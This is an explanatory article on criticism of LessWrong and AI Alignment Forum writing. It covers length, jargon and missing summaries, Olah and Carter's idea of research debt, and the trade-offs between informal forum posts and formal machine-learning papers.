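# Complaints about LessWrong and Alignment Forum writing: length, jargon and missing summaries

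## The two forums and the idea of research debt

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of it first appears as posts on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Machine-learning researchers and many of the forums' own members have complained for years that these posts are hard to read. The posts are long, use vocabulary that outsiders don't share, and often lack a summary, so every reader has to work out the main point alone.

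People disagree on the remedy. Some want authors to write shorter, plainer posts with a summary at the top. Others accept the drawbacks of the informal style because it gets ideas out early. A third group would let authors keep writing as they do now and have someone else explain their ideas.

### Who may post, and what a post must contain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of his blog posts on how to reason towards true beliefs and good decisions. Much of the site's vocabulary comes from these posts, which number about 700 and are known as the Sequences. In LessWrong's guide for new users, the lead moderator compares them to calculus at a mathematics conference, because members expect each other to know phrases like "making beliefs pay rent" and "conservation of expected evidence". Newcomers can start with a selection of 50. The moderator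 also warns that the site suits people who don't mind reading a lot.

Anyone can open an account and submit a post, but moderators check each person's first post and first comment before it goes live. New users start with a limit of one post a week and three comments a day. In a message to first-time posters, LessWrong describes itself as somewhere between a forum and a university or academic journal, and asks them to make the main point obvious in the first couple of paragraphs. This is close to what the critics want from everybody, but the moderators ask it only of newcomers. The lead moderator tells them in a guide that once they are established, they can get away with a "literary" opening that starts somewhere else.

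Established users publish without prior review, but in 2026 LessWrong announced that it would automatically reject any post, including theirs, that scores too high on a detector of AI-written text. It also announced that authors must put such text in labelled blocks. The rule concerns AI authorship, and established users still don't have to include a summary.

The Alignment Forum is narrower. It opened in beta in July 2018 and officially that October, replacing an older site called the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the *AI Alignment Forum* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The LessWrong team runs it, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. The forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the membership at 50 to 100 people, who can post without review. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about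 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. Non-members can also submit posts, which appear on LessWrong while they await a decision. The forum promises to decide within three days and to give at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection.

The Alignment Forum restricts membership, and some people find it hard to get in. In *the alignment forum should have more transparent membership*, a researcher who had applied three times complained that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the forum. An administrator replied that members are more like curators than authors, since any member can promote other people's posts from LessWrong, and that most people with posts on the forum are not members. The administrator said membership is restricted because almost every researcher the team consulted before the launch refused to take part in an open forum, given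 the quality of most online discussion.

The forum's entry rules don't require posts to take any particular form, though. Its rule of thumb is that a thought is welcome if its author would raise it at a research workshop or with a colleague in the lab. The founders preferred immediate publication to the slower route through journals and conferences, and they saw readers' votes as a kind of peer review.

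A machine-learning researcher comes to such a post with different habits, because the field publishes mainly at conferences with strict rules. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires a genuine and informative abstract for its 2027 meeting, partly because reviewers use abstracts to choose which papers to review. It tells authors to cite all related work, and it rejects without review any submission whose main text is longer than nine pages. Reviewers then assess the paper without knowing the authors' names, and authors who submitted by September 16, 2026 get a decision on December 9, twelve weeks later.

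NeurIPS, the other big machine-learning conference in this comparison, has much the same rules. Papers are limited to nine pages, review is anonymous, and authors must cite and discuss any earlier paper that influenced their work. NeurIPS also asks for a paragraph explaining each accepted paper to the general public without jargon. Its template limits the abstract to one paragraph, and under its checklist authors should state their claims in the abstract or introduction, with the important assumptions and limitations.

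The contrast is a little weaker than these rules imply. Appendices can be any length, although reviewers need not read them, so a "nine-page" paper can easily be a fifty-page document in which the authors have marked the nine pages that matter most. Both conferences also let authors post a preprint before review, typically on arXiv, the moderated server where most machine-learning papers first appear, so readers often see a paper before any reviewer has approved it. They can still rely on it having an abstract, a bounded main text and a list of references. Some forum posts have all three, but readers cannot count on it.

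### Research debt

The vocabulary people now use to discuss this problem comes from outside the forums. Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher, founded Distill, an online journal devoted to clear explanation. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay that Olah mostly wrote and Shan Carter illustrated, compares learning a research field to climbing a mountain. Newcomers have to struggle through everything their predecessors left behind before they can add work of their own. People expect the climb to be hard and treat it as a rite of passage. Olah and Carter see it instead as a debt that the field has run up. They think much of the labour is avoidable, because researchers could build paths and staircases, meaning outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks.

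"Research Debt" takes the comparison from software. Programmers use "technical debt" for the later trouble caused by code that was quick to write. Managers use "institutional debt" for the bad practices that creep in when an organisation grows fast. Both are easy to build up and hard to get rid of. A researcher who publishes a result and moves on saves the time a good explanation would have taken, but anyone who wants to build on the result then has to spend longer understanding it. The analogy is imperfect because a software team usually has to live with its own bad code, whereas a researcher leaves most of the debt to strangers.

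Olah and Carter name four forms of research debt, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page quotes the list in full:

- **Poor exposition.** No good explanation of an important idea exists, and people have to struggle to understand it.
- **Undigested ideas.** Most ideas start off rough. They become far easier once somebody has found the right analogies, language and ways of thinking.
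- **Bad abstractions and notation.** A field gets stuck with the first formalism it develops. Physicists, for example, call an object with *extra* electrons negative.
- **Noise.** Countless papers compete for attention, with no easy way to filter them. A reader often wants one sentence on what a paper found, and has to fight the paper to get it.

Olah and Carter think experts feel research debt mainly as noise. The complaint about missing summaries is mostly a complaint about noise. Jargon is harder to classify, since a private term may be a useful one that nobody has explained to outsiders, or a bad one that the field should drop.

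The essay also makes the less obvious claim that better prose would clear only part of the debt. The rest is a shortage of digested ideas, at least in public. Researchers often have a much more developed version of an idea than the one in print, but keep it to themselves because journals and conferences would not usually publish it. Olah and Carter also argue that when people cannot explain an idea well, they often do not understand it as well as they could. Good notation and pictures help the thinker as much as the audience.

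The Alignment Forum invites workshop-stage ideas, which are still undigested. Olah and Carter see nothing wrong with that in itself, because young ideas naturally go through a stage of debt, as prototypes do in engineering. The harm comes when researchers stop there. A short summary at the top of a half-digested post will help readers decide sooner whether to read it, but it cannot make an idea clear if the author does not yet understand it clearly.

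### Interpretive labour and the arithmetic of explaining

Communicating an idea takes effort, which the explainer and the reader can split in different ways. Olah and Carter call this effort interpretive labour, a term they take from earlier writers (their references include David Graeber's book *The Utopia of Rules* and an essay by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, both from 2015). At the extremes, the explainer either does so much of the work that the audience never notices the idea was difficult, or does the minimum and leaves the audience to work out the rest.

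With one explainer and one listener it may not matter much who does the work. Writing is different, because the author explains once and every reader pays separately. If *a* is the effort of explaining and *b* is the effort each reader then needs, the total for one text with *N* readers is about

*a* + *bN*

In an invented example, an author spends 10 hours on a post and 200 people each take an hour to read it, so the second term accounts for 200 of the 210 total hours. If the author spends 5 more hours editing and this cuts the reading time to 45 minutes, the total falls to 15 + 150 = 165 hours. Each reader saves a quarter of an hour, so the editing reduces the total once the post has more than 20 readers (5 ÷ 0.25 = 20). In general, extra work on a text is worth doing when the number of readers exceeds the extra hours divided by the hours saved per reader.

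Olah's example is more extreme. More than 100,000 people read his average blog post, so saving each of them one second saves about 28 hours in total, which the essay rounds to 30.

Olah and Carter introduce the formula for a slightly different case, a group of *N* researchers who are all trying to understand each other. Each member explains once, which takes effort *a*, and then has to understand everyone else, which takes effort *b* per person. As the group grows, each member's explaining takes no more effort than before, but the reading increases until nobody can keep up with everyone. People respond by specialising, and the field fragments. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each researcher has 200 hours a year for this and writes one text. With 10 hours of writing and 1 hour of reading per text, a researcher can follow 190 colleagues. With 15 hours of writing and 45 minutes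 of reading, the number rises to 246. On this account, careful writing lets a field grow larger before it fragments.

The model is useful, but it leaves out several things that bear directly on the quarrel over forum posts.

The most important is that the author bears *a* and other people bear *bN*. In the example above, editing takes the author 5 hours and saves the readers 50, none of which go to the author. Even in a group where everybody both reads and writes, each member does best when all the others edit carefully and they do not, and pointing out the total doesn't change that. If everyone reasons this way, nobody edits, and they are all worse off than if everyone had.

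The sum also treats all hours as equal. If the author is one of a few people who can do a certain kind of research, and many of the readers are just curious, an hour of the author's time may be worth several of theirs. At a ratio of five to one, the break-even point in the example rises from 20 readers to 100. A popular post would still easily reach 100 readers, but a technical note for a few dozen specialists would not.

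If 50 of the 200 readers give up on the unedited post after 20 minutes, the total falls from 210 hours to about 177, because the model counts the rest of their reading time as time saved. It has no term for what a reader gains by understanding the idea, or for what the field loses when a capable researcher glances at a post and leaves. If the complaints about the forums are right, the loss to the field could well be larger than all the wasted reading time.

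### Why so few researchers distil

Olah and Carter call the remedy distillation, which means reworking difficult research to make it easier to understand. (Machine learning has an unrelated method of the same name.) In 2017 they thought almost nobody was doing it, and they considered several explanations.

One is bad incentives. Researchers may want their work to look difficult, to hide that it is dull or irreproducible, or to keep competitors from catching up. Olah and Carter accept that such motives exist but doubt that they drive most good researchers, who in their experience don't think it worthwhile to divert energy from getting results. They also reject the idea that people dislike the work. Many people want to do it, they say, but lack a career path, places to learn and role models, because the research community does not count an explanation as a real contribution. Olah had benefited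 from informal support for this kind of work, but found it too unreliable for others to build a career on. These claims rest on the experience of two people who specialised in explaining things, and they offer no survey or count to support them. They acknowledge that other fields may be different.

Their answer was to build an "ecosystem" around Distill. Distill went on hiatus in 2021, but their vocabulary is still in use. In *Distillation and research debt*, Lizka (2022) recommended the essay to the effective altruism community and urged readers to post summaries and explanations of muddled concepts. The AI Alignment Forum now has a category for posts on distillation, which includes John Wentworth's *Call For Distillers*.

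Olah and Carter argue that a good explanation often transforms the idea, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They say that one person writing a textbook is not enough, because no one has the energy to polish every idea from scratch, and that a field cannot hand the work to less skilled non-experts. If Olah and Carter are right, the people best able to distil alignment research are largely those already busy producing it, whose time is especially valuable.

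## The case that authors should write shorter, plainer posts with summaries

An author who has just finished a post understands it better than anyone else and can usually shorten it faster than a stranger could. Raymond Arnold's *Practicing Brevity* (2017), a LessWrong essay, opens by telling people who want to save the world to learn to write shorter essays with good summaries. Arnold had spent a week discussing a controversy in the effective altruism movement, then tried to catch up on the movement's other recent writing. The most rigorous writing was also the longest, and Arnold gave up, overwhelmed. Arnold argues, in line with the *a* + *bN* sum, that brevity saves readers more time than the author spends on it, and that authors get faster with practice.

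Critics complain about length, jargon and missing summaries. A post can have one of these faults without the others, and fixing one sometimes makes another worse.

### Length

*The low Information Density of Eliezer Yudkowsky & LessWrong*, a LessWrong post, calls the site's writing unnecessarily wordy. Its author thinks Yudkowsky can get to the point when forced to, as in a TED talk with a ten-minute limit. Long books suit people with the time and motivation to read them, the author says, but most people search for a topic and read the shortest summary they find. The author accepts that elaboration can prevent misunderstandings, but thinks many posts could make exactly the same points in fewer words.

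Commenters sharply criticized the complaint's evidence. Readers had already heavily downvoted two of the three wordy examples. The third was by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who told readers where they could stop and then filled the last third of the post with quotations. The complaint's example of concise writing came from Hacker News, a technology discussion site, but it was probably a short question of the kind LessWrong puts in a separate short-form section.

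One commenter then spent five minutes counting words. The top ten LessWrong posts of the previous 24 hours averaged 2,581 words, and the top posts on Hacker News averaged 2,876. The commenter acknowledged that the count covers a single day, ignores comments, gives popular and unpopular posts equal weight, and leaves out a book that was on Hacker News that day. (The Hacker News average also ends in .125, which is impossible for ten whole numbers, so it probably covers eight posts.) Still, LessWrong posts don't look unusually long by this count. At 250 words a minute, 2,581 words take about ten minutes to read, and a nine-page conference paper usually takes longer. The commenter also said that two posts of the same length can differ a lot in how much the reader learns from them. Nobody in the thread measured that.

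Another reply defended repetition, arguing that readers supply their own context when a statement is short, and that several examples of the same point leave less room for misreading.

Alex Wennerberg's *Why is every rationalist blog post way too long?* (2026) makes the harsher complaint that rationalist bloggers don't seem to have the impulse to cut, because they treat verbosity as "a substitute for thoroughness". Wennerberg cut a piece on Catholic miracles by about 70%, to 2,700 words. While researching it, Wennerberg skimmed a 25,000-word post by Scott Alexander, a blogger whose essays are among LessWrong's core readings. Wennerberg thinks rationalist bloggers add layers of detail when they should be questioning the one or two assumptions they started from. The example given is a 9,000-word essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, with over 100 references, which concludes that nicotine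 is not addictive and is good for people who don't smoke it. Wennerberg thinks nicotine is addictive and harmful, and that most readers already knew this.

None of these examples is alignment research, and the nicotine essay's alleged fault is that it is wrong, which cutting it to 900 words would not fix. The point about assumptions applies better to alignment posts. A reader of a long post can check forty details and still miss the premise that the conclusion depends on, and so can the author. But the author could fix this without shortening the post, by saying which premise matters most.

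### Private vocabulary

The *LessWrong FAQ* says the site makes progress by building on many shared ideas. A community that works this way needs short names for those ideas. Critics object to names that save no effort and to names that mean different things to different readers.

Users collected examples of the first kind in a thread called *What is some unnecessarily obscure jargon that people here...* One disliked hearing programmers' terms in everyday contexts, such as "my algorithm for choosing a restaurant". Another complained about formal logic symbols used where a sentence of English would do, and said they had been intimidating before he or she learned to read them. Someone also pointed out that "distill" sounds as if it means making a text denser, when forum users mean the opposite. Most of this is only irritating, since an outsider can still work out what a phrase like the restaurant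 one means.

Readers have more trouble with a term they think they understand. *Editing Advice for EA Forum Users*, by an editor who reviews drafts for LessWrong and first gave the advice there, uses "Goodhart" as an example. Some people use it for the warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a goal. Others mean the much stronger claim that stated and intended objectives diverge dangerously when pushed to the limit. Two people can therefore agree that a plan "has a Goodhart problem" but disagree about how bad that is. The editor also mentions "fire alarm", which authors use as if somebody could pull one to warn the world about advanced AI, even though the post that introduced the term argues that no such alarm exists.

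Academics also have trouble looking up terms. A commenter on Marius Hobbhahn's *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) reported that searches for some terms led only to LessWrong and blog posts, while other terms already had a different meaning in academic work. Readers can at least look up the first kind on LessWrong, but searching for the second may lead them to the wrong literature.

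The editor advises writing for people who know significantly less than the intended audience, with links, examples and shorter sentences. One invented example, modelled on the drafts, is a 49-word sentence about the risk of "mesa optimizers" (roughly, trained systems that pursue goals of their own) arising even when the training process is "myopic" (concerned only with the short term). The editor's three-sentence rewrite is much easier to follow, but at 67 words it is over a third longer, and it still defines neither term. Authors who follow the advice about jargon will often write longer posts, which may not satisfy the people who complain about length.

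Dense posts are hard work even for the people who run the site. In *JargonBot Beta Test*, the announcement of an experimental glossary tool, a LessWrong staff member said that understanding an important technical post well enough to recommend it takes 5 to 10 hours, though some colleagues find it easier. The moderators feature about three posts a week in an email to more than 30,000 subscribers, and readable posts are more likely to be chosen because more people read them. Editing a post to make it more readable therefore improves its chance of being featured, a benefit to the author that the *a* + *bN* sum leaves out. That benefit is uncertain, though, and a specialist writing for a few dozen colleagues may not care about it.

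### What readers cannot decide without a summary

Before starting a post, a reader has to decide whether to read it, how much to read and where to begin. LessWrong helps a little by showing an excerpt and the reading time when someone hovers over a title. The excerpt is useful if the author opened with the main point, but moderators expect this only of newcomers.

*Using the executive summary style*, a post on LessWrong's sister site, the EA Forum, complains that many valuable texts on AI risk are long blog posts without a clear summary or a structure that readers can skim. Its author, who works on AI governance, wants effective altruist researchers, wherever they publish, to copy policy briefs, which put the key points first for people who have to decide quickly. The summary should state the takeaways themselves instead of announcing topics with phrases like "In this section I will discuss".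 The author suggests imagining a busy person who reads the summary on the way to a meeting with the writer, and asking what that person needs for a useful discussion.

The post tries this on Gwern's essay about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that developers could get highly intelligent AI simply by building bigger neural networks. The essay already had a summary, but it was wordy, hard to skim, and left out interesting material on which AI labs would pursue scaling. Someone who reads only the post's replacement will know what the essay argues and where it is out of date. The new summary starts with the claim and the evidence that GPT-3, then OpenAI's latest language model, had improved on its predecessors mostly by being bigger. It then explains what would follow if the trend continued and organisations kept spending. It adds that Gwern had thought other organisations unlikely to build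 much bigger models, and that Google and Microsoft had since done so.

A summary also lets readers skip the rest of a post if they don't need it. After its own summary, *Practicing Brevity* tells anyone who already understands the point to stop and read something else.

The main objection came from a member of the EA Forum's team, who commented on the executive-summary post that some people would read only the summary and miss the reasoning, which is often the most valuable part. The team member added that authors like Scott Alexander do better when a hook draws readers into the discussion. Another commenter answered that a good summary covers the reasoning as well as the conclusions. The team member was tempted to have the posting form suggest a summary for long posts, but the team had not made this a priority, and the commenter thought it should be optional anyway.

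Another reader objected in a comment on Arnold's essay that stories and transitions give people time to digest one idea before the next, and that very compressed writing takes that time away. That seems right, but it is a reason to keep the long version below the summary.

### The TL;DR habit

"TL;DR" began as a rude reply to long messages online, before authors adopted it as a label for their own summaries. Arnold's January 2017 essay had one. In December 2017, Luke Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* set out a more formal version for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His first recommendation is to open with a summary of the key takeaways, each linked to the section that supports it, so that readers can examine the ones they doubt.

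Muehlhauser also wants authors to say which considerations matter most, how confident they are in each major claim, and what support they have for it, so that readers can judge how far to change their minds. This addresses most of Wennerberg's complaint, since it shows which assumptions the conclusions depend on. Muehlhauser criticises his own report on carbohydrates and obesity for not making clear that randomised trials had influenced his conclusions most. His model of extreme transparency is a charity review with 125 endnotes, but he thinks most analysts shouldn't go that far. The EA Forum later republished Muehlhauser's document with an introduction that called reasoning transparency a key value of effective altruism.

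Arnold's procedure takes less work. The author writes the essay, writes a summary that lists every insight in it, and then asks whether anyone still needs the essay. Often the summary is enough. The full text is worth keeping if readers couldn't tell from the summary alone why the idea matters or how to act on it.

Nobody seems to have counted how many forum posts have a TL;DR. *The value of content density* says the EA Forum "makes great use" of them and recommends one for almost every post longer than a page, but this is only an impression, and it is about LessWrong's sister site. On LessWrong, the complaint about low information density and Hobbhahn's post both have TL;DRs, but people who write about communication are hardly typical authors.

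Hobbhahn's 74-word summary, at the top of a post that LessWrong lists as a 15-minute read, is a good example. In the first sentence, he gives his main finding, that academics seem increasingly open to arguments about the risks of advanced AI, and recommends having many such conversations. In the second, he admits that he had underestimated how much related work academics had already done, and that safety researchers sometimes reinvent it. The third gives practical advice: technical discussion got more interest than alarmism, and explaining was better received than trying to convince. He leaves out how he knows this, but an "executive summary" directly below gives the number of people he talked to and what he counted as a conversation.

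A TL;DR can also be too technical for most of its potential readers. Kosoy's post on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which LessWrong used to demonstrate the glossary tool, is about how an agent should reason about a universe that the agent is itself part of. Its five-sentence TL;DR introduces infra-Bayesian physicalism as a decision theory that "realizes naturalized induction", then refers to "infra-Bayesian hypotheses" and the "bridge transform". Specialists can tell exactly what is new, but everyone else learns only that the post is not for them. Starting with one plain sentence about the topic would have served both groups.

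### Does the style put machine-learning researchers off?

Critics often assume that better writing would bring in machine-learning researchers who currently ignore the forums. Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study, published in December 2022, that bears on this. They recruited 28 randomly selected authors of papers at the 2021 NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML conferences (ICML is the International Conference on Machine Learning), and gave them eight introductions to AI safety. Participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. From most to least preferred, the order was:

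1. Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" (introduction and first three posts of a blog series)
2. Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (first 48 minutes of a talk)
3. Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns"
4. John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment"
5. Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" (talk)
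7. Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning"
8. Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (first 37 minutes of a talk)

Some adjacent items on the list, including Gates and Bowman, were too close to separate. The last three items were popular among effective altruists, and Gates concluded that material effective altruists like may not work for machine-learning researchers. Participants preferred technical pieces written for their field, usually by people in it. In their written answers, they complained about philosophical approaches, speculation, an emphasis on fears or existential risk, and a lack of empirical evidence. They also wanted to hear from AI researchers.

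The recurring criticisms do not include length, jargon or missing summaries, but the study was unlikely to detect such complaints. Gates and Burns deliberately chose fairly short materials aimed mostly at machine-learning researchers, and few of the eight were forum posts. In the ratings, a 48-minute talk came second and a 37-minute talk came last. The ratings reflect content as well as style. One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's series spends little time on AI risk, so researchers may have preferred it because it gave them less to object to.

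Hobbhahn had many more conversations, though without a fixed set of questions. During his master's degree and doctorate he discussed AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, mostly PhD students, in everything from short chats to invited talks. Most were more open than he had expected. They disliked alarmism, and were more likely to take him seriously when he began with a technical problem, such as how to understand what happens inside a neural network, than when he began with human extinction. Many confused AI safety with fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI, which he blames on the safety community's failure to explain itself.

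He also found that PhD students and postdocs tended not to take a blog post seriously, but would take a paper seriously even if it was only a preprint. This suggests that the format puts people off before they have read much of the prose. Yet one of the three write-ups he found most useful to send was "AGI safety from first principles", which he linked to on the Alignment Forum, so academics can take a forum text seriously if it is clear enough. This is one person's recollection, and he acknowledges that his pitch and his academic standing improved over the same years. Even the academics he persuaded rarely changed what they worked on.

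A newer survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked 111 AI experts about AI safety concepts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different final goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. An author who uses the term without defining it would lose most of these experts, and the definition takes only one sentence. The experts least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with such concepts. The paper concludes that communication should start with clear conceptual foundations, but the finding is a correlation, and people who aren't worried about AI have little reason to learn the vocabulary, however well somebody explains it.

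Many researchers may never have read a LessWrong post. *Why don't most AI researcher engage with Less Wrong?* describes a partner returning from a major machine-learning conference where nobody mentioned LessWrong or Yudkowsky, even to criticise them. The account is second-hand and covers one conference. If it is typical, clearer posts would reach these researchers only when someone they trust passes one on.

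## The case for informal posts, and the dispute over academic papers

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, told Yudkowsky on Twitter that he read a much higher share of Yudkowsky's papers than of his blog posts. Yudkowsky answered that he had tried writing papers and they took far too much time. He guessed that "100x the output you like less" would have more impact on the world. A commenter on *The low Information Density of Eliezer Yudkowsky & LessWrong* quoted the exchange but warned that it isn't specifically about concision. Yudkowsky was defending posts against papers, and someone could agree with him and still put a three-sentence summary at the top of a post.

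The commenter thinks the real trade-off is between conciseness and time spent writing. For a long time, people could read about some of the community's theories of rational choice only in posts, and then in a long paper by Yudkowsky. Polished 20-page papers later covered much of the same material. In the commenter's view, the authors could have finished them sooner only by neglecting other work.

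### Ten colleagues or a whole field

The more people will read a post, the more editing it deserves. In the earlier invented example, five hours of editing saved each reader 15 minutes, so 20 readers together saved as much time as the writer spent. The same editing on a note for ten colleagues would save them two and a half hours in total, less than it took. If a thousand people across the field read the post, it would save them 250 hours.

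Authors often don't know which of these they are writing, because a note on a public forum can reach people they didn't have in mind. A sensible policy might be to post the rough version and rewrite it if strangers start reading it.

The argument for jargon is similar. One alignment researcher argued on LessWrong that it takes less effort to write for people who already share your rough approach, and that it is often acceptable if others have trouble following. Those readers don't need a definition of "mesa optimizer", and would have to read past it. The same researcher agreed that complex arguments aimed at the general public take a lot of effort. Another commenter replied that anyone who thinks AI will kill everyone must sooner or later explain this to everyone, so the community must keep its ability to talk to outsiders.

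### Comments as peer review

Informal posts also get feedback sooner. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. A neuroscientist who switched to publishing on LessWrong called the wait for peer review an insane slowdown. The neuroscientist also pointed out that experts discuss journal articles in private, while the discussion of a post is there for anyone to read. (That contrast is weaker for ICLR, which publishes its reviews.)

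Peer review is not always careful, either. In 2021, the machine-learning academic Colin Raffel wrote that the latest reviews of his papers were mostly "cursory and incorrect", apart from a few good points. He was not a neutral judge, because he had just had papers rejected. He held the essay, *Throwback Thursday*, back until 2026 for fear of seeming grumpy.

Comments can be much more thorough than that. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, studied "grokking" in small neural networks, where a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then after much more training suddenly does well on those too. One commenter argued that the sudden change was an artefact of the training algorithm, and gave a worked example with 101 parameters. In January 2023 the commenter retracted the argument, explained which unstated assumption was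 wrong, and added results from running the example, so readers can see both the mistake and the correction.

But nobody has to comment on a forum post, whereas a conference assigns reviewers to the papers it considers, including the dull and difficult ones. A post that is hard to read will probably get less scrutiny, and its author may take the lack of criticism for agreement.

### Papers are hard to read too

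Forum readers also complain about academic writing. One LessWrong user spent about two hours on the papers and websites of academic safety groups, and found the work fairly quick to summarise but hard to connect to reducing the risk from advanced AI. Another user said that summarising the huge number of forum posts for academics is just as difficult, and that people on each side underestimate how hard their own material is to learn because they already know it.

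An academic might reply that the papers already have an audience. One commenter noted that the professors all had more than 1,000 citations, and half had more than 10,000. Another said that in machine learning it is the author's job to explain why readers should care, and that safety research should be no different. By that standard, the academics too had failed to explain why readers should care.

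A machine-learning researcher with an academic background conceded that papers take extra work and that people often write them to impress reviewers, but said forum research often seemed "even more difficult to understand". Colleagues who didn't know the safety literature had told this researcher the same.

### Krueger's dialogue

In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, posted a short dialogue on LessWrong. He called it a stylised account of a few conversations with safety researchers outside academia.

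Krueger tells alignment researchers to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning venues. They reply that this is a lot of work and that everyone they want to talk to is already working with them. He says that people they don't know might have useful expertise, and that machine-learning researchers are taking AI risk more seriously. They accept this but say they don't know how to write such papers. When he says they should learn or hire someone to help, they answer that perhaps they should, but they are all too busy and nobody wants to do it. Krueger concludes that this is an incentive problem, and that funders should pay them only if they produce work that outsiders can read and judge.

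He then adds, more cynically, that not publishing is a good way to build a "moat" around one's research, because anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to the people already there, and no better-qualified competitor can make those people's work obsolete.

Transformer later presented the researchers' excuses as three reasons that people in their position tend to give. This makes the excuses sound more like survey results than Krueger's account did.

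Commenters attacked the moat theory first. One said newcomers don't need to talk to anybody because they can follow a link to the Alignment Forum and read the research for free. Another said that publishing only on LessWrong makes it easier for others to take your ideas, which is the opposite of a moat. A third suggested two simpler explanations: either papers aren't worth the effort, or people exaggerate the effort because formatting and peer review are boring. Krueger replied that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. He meant that not publishing protects researchers from competition whether or not they intend it, and that more competition would push them to write more clearly. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence that any researcher had benefited this way, and boredom seems enough to explain why researchers don't publish papers.

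The more serious objection was that writing papers takes time away from research. A researcher who works on neuroscience and AI estimated that, for some projects, getting results into a machine-learning conference would at least halve the time left for research and for explaining it to other safety researchers. Funders would then be paying for visible signs of progress and getting less actual progress. The researcher preferred to write technical posts full of jargon for insiders and accessible posts for everyone else. Anyone able to write a machine-learning paper can also write a blog post without the safety jargon, which takes far less time and, the researcher thought, is about as likely to reach machine-learning people. The researcher had never published a peer-reviewed paper on alignment, but wrote posts for neuroscientists and emailed them questions and drafts. Some replied that nobody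 outside their own circle had read their papers so closely.

One commenter answered that publication is a public good, so researchers who consider only whether publishing is worth it for themselves will publish too little, just as authors edit too little.

David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, replied that safety researchers don't explain things well enough even to each other. If they made their posts clearer, he argued, turning them into papers would take far less extra work. He added that without reviewers, people can easily mistake half-finished or duplicated work for progress. Manheim thought that the researcher who emailed neuroscientists was unusually energetic and that most people would find it easier to reach outsiders with a paper. He also recommended starting with arXiv, which has many of the benefits and avoids the wait for review.

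### What it costs to turn a post into a paper

People had already argued about arXiv in 2022, when another researcher urged forum authors to put their best posts there so that Google Scholar would find them and other papers could cite them more easily. One commenter, who used to summarise evidence for governments and companies, had almost always left out anything that such databases didn't index. For a post that already looked like a paper, the researcher thought submission could take under an hour if all went well, and a commenter with 28 papers on arXiv usually needed less than 15 minutes.

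Manheim listed three projects that had gone from the forums to arXiv, with rough figures for the work involved:

| Project | Work on the original | Extra work for arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Why people work on agent foundations (the theory of how ideal agents reason) | Under 20 hours of writing | About 110 to 150 hours |
| Types of Goodhart's law | Well under 300 hours | About 100 hours |
| Modelling the risks of transformative AI | 1,000 to 3,000 hours | A few dozen hours of editing, costing a couple of thousand dollars |

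The top row is the best documented. Manheim's co-author had logged 89 hours on the conversion, and Manheim then added 20 to 60 hours. He put the total at close to 150 hours, which surprised him. The under-20 figure is a guess and excludes most of the reading and thinking, which happened during the project in the bottom row.

These are only three projects, but for large ones the extra work was a small share of the total. A team that has spent a thousand hours on research saves little by skipping the last few dozen. Converting a 20-hour post into a paper takes as long as writing seven or more others. That is far below Yudkowsky's hundred, but still a good reason not to convert every post.

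If the only benefit were saving each reader 15 minutes, it would take 600 readers to make up for 150 hours of work. But people convert posts into papers mainly to reach new readers, and this calculation leaves that benefit out. Manheim reported that the Goodhart paper had 7 citations in its first year and about 50 more after that. The other two papers were only a year old and had no citations recorded on Google yet.

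Much of the 150 hours improved the paper. Manheim considered the additional writing, figures and citations valuable, but not the work of adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with margins and diagrams in LaTeX, the typesetting system that arXiv prefers. Nobody recorded how much time went to each kind of work. This complicates his later argument that clearer posts would make papers quick to produce. If authors put the figures and citations into the post, the conversion takes less time but the post takes more, so only the formatting is purely extra work for the academic route.

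Another commenter's rule of thumb was that a post probably doesn't belong on arXiv if it took less than about 300 hours of work. The commenter warned that arXiv's moderators reject weak research as well as badly formatted research, and that a researcher's first project usually isn't good enough. The agent-foundations paper took well under 300 hours, counting only the writing and conversion, and arXiv accepted it.

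### The grokking post

Nanda took the advice literally and uploaded a PDF printout of the grokking post to arXiv, which rejected it as a "blog post". Commenters blamed the formatting, since the content was solid machine-learning research and one of arXiv's moderators had apparently liked it. Nanda then paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, but arXiv rejected that version too, without explanation, and he gave up for the time being.

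The work did eventually become an expanded academic paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, which appeared on January 12, 2023, five months after the original post. The paper had three more authors than the post. In the acknowledgements, Nanda, Chan and colleagues thanked over 30 people for feedback or correspondence and two others for substantial editing. ICLR accepted the paper for an oral presentation and listed it in the top 25%.

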